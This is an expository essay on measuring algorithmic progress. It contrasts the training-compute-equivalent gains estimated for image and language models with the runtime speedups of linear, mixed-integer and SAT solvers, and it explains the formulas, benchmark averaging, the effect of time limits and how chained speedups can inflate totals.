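# Comparing training-compute equivalents with runtime speedups of solvers and chess engines

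## What is being compared, and where the comparison comes from

Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that lets a computer reach the same result with less computation. Researchers have measured it in programs that plan factory production, check logical formulas, play chess and recognise images. They often express it as a doubling time, the time in which the software's measured efficiency doubles. A program that is twice as efficient does the same work on half the hardware, so the doubling time can be compared with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the density of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every one to two years.

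*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) plots doubling times for language models, computer vision, linear programming, SAT solving and a survey of general algorithms on a single axis, with a dashed line at two years for Moore's law. It reports that rates vary widely between fields and problem sizes, but are often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years. Its own estimate for language models, fitted to evaluations from 2012 to 2023, is a doubling about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

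The points on that axis measure different things. The eight-month figure refers to the computation used to train a language model, which the developer does once per model. The figures for linear programming and SAT refer to the work a finished program does each time a user runs it on a problem. Halving a solver's running time makes every answer faster, but halving the computation needed to train a model does not necessarily reduce the computation needed for each answer.

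### Solvers, chess engines and trained models

A linear program is the problem of choosing a list of numbers x that minimises a linear cost cᵀx, while satisfying the linear equations Ax = b and keeping each number between a lower and an upper limit (Bixby 2017, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Grötschel 2014) gives students an example with two foods. A cook buys x₁ units of potatoes and x₂ units of beans, at a cost of 1 per unit. The diet needs enough protein (2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3) and enough carbohydrate (x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3), and the cheapest diet is one unit of each. The US Army's real diet problem had 77 unknowns and 9 constraints, and solving it in 1947 took 120 person-days on hand-operated desk calculators.

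A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send out. The usual method first drops that requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 3.5, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with the variable at 3 or less and one with it at 4 or more, and repeats the process on each. Solving one mixed-integer problem can therefore require solving a very large number of linear ones.

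In a SAT (Boolean satisfiability) problem, the task is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the answer is yes, because the formula is true whenever b is true. With only a few variables, one can try every combination, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and good solvers rule out most of them without trying them. For all three kinds of problem, researchers call one concrete problem an instance.

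A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. It searches possible continuations, scores the positions where they end, and plays the move with the best outcome it finds, so more time per move generally means deeper search and stronger play. Its strength is measured in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds data through the function, measures its errors and changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the errors. A language model is trained on text, and its errors are in predicting the next word or piece of a word. Running the model after training means computing outputs for new inputs without changing the parameters.

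Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go once into producing a model. Runtime compute is the compute that each use of a finished system takes, such as solving an instance, choosing a move or answering a query. For trained models, people also call it inference compute. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new training method cuts the training compute needed to match an older method's performance. A runtime speedup is the old program's solving time divided by the new program's, on the same task and the same machine.

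The split between the two kinds of software is imperfect, because solvers and chess engines also involve one-off compute (computation before use that all later uses share). Solver developers tune their programs' settings on large test collections before release, and modern chess engines contain trained networks. A runtime speedup does not include this compute.

### From solver benchmarks to a general claim

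Solver developers compared software gains with hardware gains well before anyone did so for machine learning. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) quotes an early example from Bixby, a co-founder of the solver company CPLEX, and his co-workers, who studied linear programming from 1987 to 2001. They estimated that a thousandfold gain from machines and another from algorithms had increased solving power a millionfold, enough to cut a model's solving time from a year to under 30 seconds in ten years.

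The claim appeared in a 2010 policy report, *Designing a Digital Future*, in which the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed federal computing research. The council wrote that in many areas algorithms had contributed far more to performance than faster processors had. It cited an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A benchmark production-planning model, a linear program, would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with the computers and algorithms of the day. In 2003 it took about one minute, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms. He also cited an algorithmic gain of about 30,000 times for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008.

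The 82 years were calculated, almost certainly from a measurement that Bixby (2022) describes in his lecture slides, *Linear Programming*. Bixby ran three generations of the CPLEX solver on a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, all on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. CPLEX 1.0 (1988) took 29.8 days, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0 (2003) took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 from first to last. The CPLEX 1.0 run began on 13 November 2002, and the slides record its progress over the following weeks.

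Multiplying 29.8 days by Grötschel's hardware factor of 1,000 gives 29,800 days, or 81.6 years. Neither man's slides show this step, but the result is so close to 82 years that this is very probably where the figure comes from. If so, the 43,000 is a runtime speedup that Bixby measured on one machine, while the 82 years is an extrapolation from it that uses a round number for processor progress.

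The council was more careful than its headline claim suggests. It said algorithms had improved remarkably in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning, but it did not quantify these gains because they were as much in quality as in execution time. It gave figures only for numerical algorithms, where old and new programs produce the same answer and can be compared by running time alone. Sherry and Thompson (2021) later pointed out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* how much of the general claim rested on data from linear solvers.

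Grace (2013) made the comparison systematically in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She asked how fast an AI system might improve once its own algorithms determined the rate, and looked for hints in the record of existing software. She covered SAT, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

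Grace's data came in units that cannot be added together. SAT solvers in competitions had improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from hardware. Go programs had gained about one stone a year, and factoring records about 5.5 digits a year. Some mixed-integer algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year. For machine learning, Grace had error rates and accuracies in speech transcription, parsing, translation and vision, but no data on training compute. That measure came later. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of the leading 2012 model had fallen 44-fold.

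Putting doubling times from different fields on a shared axis requires a common unit. Grace did not need one, because she asked how large the software gain was relative to the hardware gain within one field. But she anticipated the problem. She wrote that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. When a chess program's speed doubles, for example, its Elo rating, the number of positions it examines and its search depth each grow along a different curve. She also distrusted gains selected after the fact, and thought it very likely that Grötschel's planning model had been chosen for the size of its speedup.

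### Turning a factor into a doubling time

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor F over t years at a steady rate. The doubling time is then

T = t × ln 2 / ln F.

For the planning model, F is 43,000 and t is 15 years, so T = 15 × ln 2 / ln 43,000 = 0.97 years, or a little under 12 months. That is 15.4 doublings in 15 years. The hardware factor of 1,000 is 10 doublings, or one every 18 months. Because the two factors multiply, their doublings add, giving 25.4 in all, or one every seven months.

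The same formula gives the doubling times in the last column below, except the one in the final row, which comes directly from a statistical fit.

| What improved | Factor | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planning model, software only (Bixby) | 43,500 | 1988–2003 | 12 months |
| Linear programming, software only (Bixby) | 3,300 | 1988–2004 | 16 months |
| 677 linear programs, geometric mean (Koch and colleagues) | 2.3 | 1997–2001 | 40 months |
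| Linear programs with over 500,000 rows (Koch and colleagues) | over 20 | 1997–2001 | 11 months or less |
| A test set of 1,852 mixed-integer programs (Bixby) | 29,530 | 1991–2007 | 13 months |
| Training of language models (Ho and colleagues) | fitted trend | 2012–2023 | 8 months |

The linear-programming rows concern one problem type and largely one company's solver, yet their values range from under a year to more than three years. Problem size accounts for much of the spread. Between 1997 and 2003, the planning model became about 91 times faster to solve. Six years of progress would have brought a speedup of about 89 times at the pace of the very large instances, but only 3.5 times at the pace of the 677 mixed instances. Grace was therefore probably right that someone chose the example for effect, but its speedup was in line with that of other very large linear programs in those years,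 though we can infer little from it about small ones.

The choice of dates also matters, because the formula spreads any gain evenly over the period. Bixby reports no significant algorithmic improvement in linear programming between 2004 and about 2015, and then roughly a threefold gain on large models up to 2022. Multiplying the earlier 3,300-fold gain by three gives a doubling time of about 31 months for 1988 to 2022, nearly twice the figure for the period that ends in 2004, though this is rough because the threefold gain applies only to large models. If Grace's 5 to 15 percent a year means speed, competition SAT solvers took 5 to 14 years to double, compared with the one or two years that Ho and colleagues call common.

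Large speedup factors are still cited for solvers. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, told a summer-school audience that mixed-integer solvers had become 6.5 million times faster in 32 years, not counting hardware gains. The figure comes from a slide by Gurobi, which sells such a solver. It implies a doubling every 17 months, which would be close to the others on the chart.

Whether it belongs there depends on three facts that a doubling time leaves out. The first is which computation the factor applies to. The eight months for language models describes training compute, while every other row of the table describes runtime. The second is the number of uses. A developer can amortize a training run over a handful of queries or over billions, so a saving on training matters less as uses increase, while a saving on each use does not. The third is the reference point, meaning the problem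 size, difficulty, performance level or compute budget at which the factor was measured. For linear programs between 1997 and 2001, the factor was 2.3 on the mixed collection but more than 20 on models with more than half a million rows.

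## How training-compute equivalents are calculated

If an old training method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the compute-equivalent gain is f. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give an example from machine translation. The 2014 model Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The Transformer, a 2017 network design that most language models now use, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for its whole training run, and it had matched Seq2Seq's English-to-French translations about 20% of the way through. It therefore needed 0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸ = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and

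f = (4.0 × 10¹⁹) / (6.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 61.

This factor is specific to a pair of models and a task. When Ho and colleagues compared transformers with all the other designs in their collection of language models, they got a gain of about 7. They also defined the gain as the factor by which one would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new design. The two definitions agree if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. Otherwise the gain depends on the level at which one compares the models.

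### Retraining to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown's main result concerns AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They first trained a public re-implementation of it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After 90 passes through the 1.28 million training images, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images, and they used this accuracy as the target. They then trained later networks, mostly with the settings that came with the public code, and noted how many passes each one took to reach the target. To calculate the training compute, they counted the operations per image with a software library, then multiplied that count by the number of images per pass and the number of passes.

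The number of images is the same for every network, so it cancels out of the ratio. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image for 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion for 4 passes, according to figures its developers supplied. The gain is therefore (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) = 44. The table lists the successive record holders.

| Network | Passes to reach the target | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
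| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Newer networks were not always cheaper. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

A 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019 is a doubling about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown point out that this factor is sensitive to details of the set-up. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped training there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters, mattered more. Under the original schedule it dropped tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks hit the target at exactly pass 31. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered it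 gradually for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

The choice of target can matter even more. Hernandez and Brown tried a second, higher target and found a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as before. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that early networks can reach an easy target just by being made larger, but may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard one.

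Retraining also gives no figure for the first system to do something new. No earlier network had reached AlexNet's level, so there is no C to divide by. Hernandez and Brown believe that such new capabilities account for more progress than the savings they could measure.

### Fitting a scaling law

Retraining is practical for image classifiers of this size but very expensive for large language models. Ho and colleagues instead collected published results and fitted a formula to them. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The version they used comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

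L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and A, B, α and β are constants.

To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the year of publication Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

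N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)),  D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)).

If b is positive, a newer model gets as much from a given dataset as an older model would have got from a larger one. The growth rate a plays the same role for parameters. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 231 models, using each one's size, dataset, date and score on standard collections of text. They tried about 90 variants of the equation and judged them by how well they predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant omits the floor E, but including it barely changes the result.

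The last step converts the growth rates, a and b, into a halving time for the required compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, because each parameter requires roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four to compute the gradients. Since C is proportional to the product of N and D, the growth rates add, and the required compute halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

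The published coefficients give a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.90 a year. Parameter efficiency alone would double in about 12 years, and data efficiency alone in about 9 months. Together they give a doubling time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 that Ho and colleagues obtained by repeating the fit on resampled data. For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At these rates, a model one year later would reach the same loss with 943 million parameters and 8.1 billion tokens, or 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 2.6 times less compute, almost entirely because the later model needs less data.

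The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. Neither rate is statistically significant by itself, because fits with a higher *a* tend to have a lower *b*, which keeps their sum fairly stable. Anson Ho, the first author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

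As a rough check on the total, Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched older ones with less compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. These figures are all plausibly consistent with the 8-month estimate, but they rest on few models.

The fitted rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large in their data. Bixby could let the 1988 solver run until it finished, but nobody has trained a 2014 language model with 22,000 times its original compute to see how well it performs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate with how economists measure productivity, as the growth that remains after accounting for inputs. It also objects that a single factor cannot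 describe methods whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in language models came from such methods.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result in either direction. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work, and the dataset doesn't record the quality of those methods. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the methods' benefit to the data. The fitted β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, which has β in its denominator, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the error is reversed. In Whitfill's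 simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in a case where better methods went with more data, and as 93% in a case where they went with less.

β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that Ho and colleagues overstate progress about ninefold, which would lengthen the doubling time of data efficiency from nine months to roughly seven years. He warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The ninefold correction is also fragile because it combines an exponent from one fit with a time coefficient from another. If something in the older data shrank both the exponent and the time coefficient in Ho and colleagues' fit by the same factor, the ratio between them would still be right. Even so, the assumption of equal methods is clearly false,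 and Ho himself calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale S, and related it to training compute F by S = k log F + b, where k describes how much extra compute helps and b now stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used a single training recipe, so differences in method between developers could not distort k. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for successive leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given S therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of k is the weakest part of this calculation because it uses only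 four models per family. Using the k from each family separately gives yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and separated the progress that all developers shared from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly 19 months between their midpoints. But the compute needed for the smallest model to pass a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers by the end of the period, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Even within one company, the compute efficiency of two models could differ more than 40-fold.

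Tracking the models that need the least training compute gives much higher rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several capability levels and, for each, identifies every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to each series gives a rate. For 2023 to 2025, the median is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author expects a lower rate for the following year, perhaps 20-fold. A reader commenting on the paper called the figure an overestimate because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and more of them have been trained in long step-by-step reasoning, which uses extra compute at runtime.

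| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in training compute | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | about 7 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models at each date | about 6-fold | about 5 months |
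| MIRI | The cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Much of this disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The compute needed to match an old model can fall 60-fold without the methods behind the best models improving 60-fold. This catch-up figure is the closest in form to a solver speedup, since both compare the best programs at each date on a fixed task. But it is also the estimate that uncounted compute is most likely to inflate, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one.

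Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Other authors have not agreed on a figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving time as an input, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the two ends of that range compound to 27-fold and 216,000-fold.

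### What the number leaves out

The calculation excludes the compute needed to run the model. GoogLeNet took 4.3 times less compute to train than AlexNet but needs 2.6 times as many operations for each image. In Ho and colleagues' fit, most of the saving comes from data, and training on less data does not reduce the compute needed to run a model with the same number of parameters.

Training efficiency and running efficiency are easily confused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it needs less "training or inference compute" for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, that do not all measure the same thing. The 8 months come from training compute, and the 7½ months come from the prices of using models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Training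 and running efficiency may well improve at similar rates, as Hernandez and Brown's few data points on running models suggest, but that needs separate evidence.

Hernandez and Brown also leave out failed experiments, because they count only the final training run. EfficientNet's developers found its design partly through an automated search over possible networks. The design needs 1.8 times less training compute than ShuffleNet v2, but that factor excludes the compute used for the search. This omission makes a compute-equivalent gain incomplete, because the gain is meant to measure one-off compute. A solver speedup also leaves out the vendor's failed ideas, but a solver benchmark is meant to measure running time, and it records all of that.

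Training-compute equivalents also leave out hyperparameter search, the trial runs that developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown mostly reused settings that others had already found. The resulting error can go in either direction, since some new methods train well under a wider range of settings and so need fewer trial runs. A solver's runtime, by contrast, includes the time it spends trying different strategies on an instance.

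Preparing the data can take a great deal of compute, particularly when a larger "teacher" model generates it. According to the Epoch AI review, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a gain of about 33-fold, but a developer starting from nothing would have to train both models, using 103% of BERT's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models of this kind, as did Ho, Denain and colleagues. They could not remove the effect of better data in general, and Ho now thinks that better data may account for most of the measured progress. He notes that gains of 10-fold a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their design. Better data has little effect on solver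 benchmarks, because the old and new programs receive the same instances and the time a solver spends simplifying them counts towards its total.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by training them further on examples of good answers or by using prompts that make them write out their reasoning. Ho and colleagues leave these methods out, and the newer estimates include them only in part, since few companies publish how much compute they use at this stage. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that each method usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The 8-month figure therefore understates progress in this respect, whereas a new solver release normally contains every improvement its developers have ready. However, some of these methods make answers longer, so each answer takes more compute to produce. If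 a solver got better results by running longer, a speedup would not count that as an improvement.

An operation count does not measure how fast the machine carries out the operations. Hernandez and Brown do not count gains from less precise arithmetic or from keeping the processors busier. They found a 10-fold fall in the operations needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier. In a public competition with the same target, the cost of training fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, although cheaper hardware and cloud services also contributed. Solver developers measure their gains in seconds, so their speedups include better use of the same processor, even when the program performs the same operations.

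## How speedups of linear, mixed-integer and SAT solvers are measured

Developers measure a runtime speedup by running the old and new programs on the same machine, with the same set of instances and the same time limit. They then compare the times and average over the set. The averaging matters more here than it did for image classifiers because solver speedups vary greatly between instances, while each image network had one target and therefore one factor.

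*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al.) lists solving times for nine mixed-integer instances, using solvers from around 2001 on a Pentium III and solvers from 2020 on a modern desktop processor. The combined speedup from software and hardware was 33-fold on one instance and 43,725-fold on another. On the second instance, the solving time fell from 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, and the number of subproblems fell from 28,354 to one.

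The running time on a single instance is also a noisy measurement. Reordering the constraints and variables leaves the problem mathematically unchanged, but it can make a mixed-integer solver search differently and greatly change its running time.

A measured speedup depends on which instances are used. According to Koch's slides on the study, MIPLIB 2017, a public benchmark of 240 mixed-integer programs, includes an instance only if at least one of the solvers its organisers tried could finish it within four hours and at least half of those solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules make sense for comparing 2017 solvers with each other, but they mean that a solver from 2001 is tested on instances chosen for being moderately hard sixteen years later.

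### Averages and time limits

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University, who maintains public benchmarks of solvers, averages with the shifted geometric mean, as he notes on his page *Decison Tree for Optimization Software*. For running times t₁ to tₙ and a shift of s seconds, it is

M = [(t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s.

The slowest instances almost entirely determine an ordinary average of solve times. A geometric mean gives the ratio on each instance equal weight, so a cut from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds counts as much as a cut from two hours to one. A shifted geometric mean reduces the influence of very short times by adding a constant, often 1 or 10 seconds, to each time before averaging.

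If an old solver needs 10, 90 and 9,990 seconds for three instances, and a new one needs 1, 10 and 90 seconds, the old solver's shifted geometric mean with a shift of 10 seconds is (20 × 100 × 10,000)^(1/3) − 10 = 261 seconds. The new solver's is (11 × 20 × 100)^(1/3) − 10 = 18 seconds, so the speedup is 14.5. Dividing the total times, 10,090 and 101 seconds, would give a speedup of 100, nearly all of it from the third instance. Some studies instead take the geometric mean of the speedups on each instance, which gives the same result as dividing the two means when there is no shift.

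Suppose every run stops after an hour. The old solver doesn't finish the third instance in that time, and the usual practice is to record the limit of 3,600 seconds as its time. The measured speedup then falls to 10.2, no matter how much longer than an hour the old solver would have needed. The table shows the speedup under other rules for recording timeouts.

| Treatment of the third instance | Measured speedup |
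| --- | --- |
| Let the old solver finish | 14.5 |
| Stop at 3,600 seconds and count 3,600 | 10.2 |
| Stop at 900 seconds and count 900 | 6.2 |
| Leave the instance out for both solvers | 7.2 |
| Stop at 3,600 seconds and count ten times that as a penalty | 22.5 |

If only the old solver fails, counting each failure as if it took exactly the time limit can understate the speedup but never overstate it. Adding a penalty for failures can overstate the speedup, as in the last row.

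The effect is much larger on real instances. Koch and colleagues calculated the speedup from the same runs on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark under several rules and got factors ranging from 37 to 8,125.

| Time limit | Failures counted at the limit | Counted at 10 times the limit | Counted at 100 times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

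### Twenty years of linear and mixed-integer solvers

For their main result, Koch and colleagues therefore calculated a speedup only for instances that both generations of solvers could finish within 24 hours, and separately counted the instances that only the new generation could solve.

For each instance, the study compared the time of the fastest old solver with that of the fastest new one. The old solvers were CPLEX 7 and Xpress 14, released between 2000 and 2002, and the new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11. For linear programs, the study added MOSEK to both groups and the Chinese solver COPT to the new one. All solvers ran with default settings on the same Intel i7 processor. This method assumes that users always pick the fastest solver for each instance, which no user does in practice, but it measures the state of the art rather than one company's progress.

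The new solvers were about 9 times faster than the old ones on the 56 of the 60 linear programs that both generations could solve, and about 50 times faster on the 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs that both could solve. Over 19 years, these speedups imply doubling times of 72 months for linear programs and 40 months for mixed-integer programs.

To estimate the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran the same CPLEX routine for network problems on the Pentium III and the i7. The mean time over 16 instances fell from 1,146 to 56 seconds, a speedup of about 20-fold. When they kept the i7's other cores busy, the mean time on the i7 rose to 121 seconds, halving the hardware gain. Multiplying the 20-fold gain by the software speedups gives total speedups of about 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programs.

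Software and hardware gains are harder to separate than these products suggest. The new solvers could use up to eight of the processor's cores, while the old ones could use only one, except for one type of linear-programming method. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore comes from cores that a Pentium III did not have, although using those cores also required software written for them.

The factor for linear programs is much smaller than the 3,300-fold gain that Bixby reported for 1988 to 2004, mostly because the two figures cover different periods. Bixby saw little progress in linear programming after 2004, and Koch and colleagues found that new codes could rarely solve a linear program that the old ones could not also solve with enough time and memory. Bixby's method of measurement was similar. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) explains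 that he ran three different methods on each model and kept the fastest time.

Of the 240 mixed-integer instances in MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern processor. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these 149 and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes. A day divided by 104 seconds is 830, but Koch and colleagues warn against calling this a speedup, because the one-day limit was arbitrary.

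Calculating a speedup requires a solution time from an older solver, just as calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires an older model that reached the target. One linear program with 29 million variables, published in 2008, remained unsolved until April 2009, when CPLEX solved it in 139 days. About ten years later, newer codes on a larger machine took 16.5 hours, a 200-fold gain. Koch and colleagues call the progress infinite for the first year, when the program went from unsolved to solved.

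### Why Bixby's series is so much steeper

Bixby calculated the speedup in mixed-integer programming by multiplying the speedups that developers measured between successive versions of CPLEX. Slides by Gurobi (2010) list eleven of these speedups, from version 1.2 in 1991 to version 11 in 2007. Their product is 29,530, so their geometric mean is about 2.5. Bixby then left CPLEX and co-founded Gurobi. Public benchmarks showed that Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11, so he continued the calculation with Gurobi's releases. He puts the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 in 2009 to version 7.0 at 43.2-fold, and the total since 1991 at about 1.3 million-fold.

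Later totals for the series are larger. The usual figure for 1990 to 2019 is about 3.5 million, a doubling every 16 months, and the 6.5 million that Grötschel took from a Gurobi slide seems to continue the series. Koch and colleagues found a speedup of 50 over 19 years, a doubling every 40 months. At Bixby's pace, the speedup over those 19 years would have been about 19,500.

If every link in a chain of version-to-version speedups uses the same instances, the geometric means multiply to exactly the speedup that a direct comparison of the first and last versions would give, because the intermediate times cancel. This holds even with a time limit, provided that every failed run is counted as taking the full limit. Chaining can inflate the total speedup when the set of instances changes from link to link.

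Multiplying the speedups between successive solver versions can overstate the total speedup if the test instances change between comparisons. In a hypothetical test with a limit of 10,000 seconds, version 1 solves an easy instance in 1,000 seconds, and versions 2 and 3 each solve it in 10. Only version 3 solves a hard instance, in 100 seconds. If a failure counts as 10,000 seconds, version 3 is 100 times as fast as version 1 on each instance. But the developers might compare versions 1 and 2 only on the easy instance, because neither solves the hard one, and versions 2 and 3 only on the hard instance, because the other has become too easy. Each comparison then gives a speedup of 100, and multiplying the two gives 10,000.

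This larger figure could still be right for the hard instance, since nobody knows how long version 1 would have taken to finish it. It is right if version 2 would also have been 100 times faster than version 1 on that instance, which neither version could finish.

According to Koch and colleagues, Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 in 2010 and found a mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 mixed-integer programs. Bixby's chain gives a speedup of 29,530 for the same two versions. Both appear to draw on the same collection, because Lodi also reports solved instances for 1,852 models with a limit of 30,000 seconds, and Bixby gives the same number of models and the same limit. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15% of these models, and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67%.

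A time limit alone cannot explain why the two figures differ by a factor of more than 400, because the capped times would cancel when the speedups in the chain are multiplied. The links in the chain therefore probably differ in their sets of instances or their rules for failures. Bixby's slides do not give the rule, so this is an inference.

| Comparison | Method | Factor | Period | Doubling time |
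| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 (Bixby) | Chained | 29,530 | 1991–2007 | 13 months |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0 (Lodi) | Direct | 67.9 | 1991–2007 | 32 months |
| CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0 | Direct | 12 | 1997–2002 | 17 months |
| CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5 | Direct | 4.7 | 2002–2012 | 54 months |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0 (Bixby) | Chained | 43.2 | 2009–2017 | 18 months |
| Best solvers, instances that both generations solved (Koch and colleagues) | Direct | 50 | 2001–2020 | 40 months |
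| Best solvers, MIPLIB 2017 with failures counted as 24 hours (Koch and colleagues) | Direct | 335 | 2001–2020 | 27 months |

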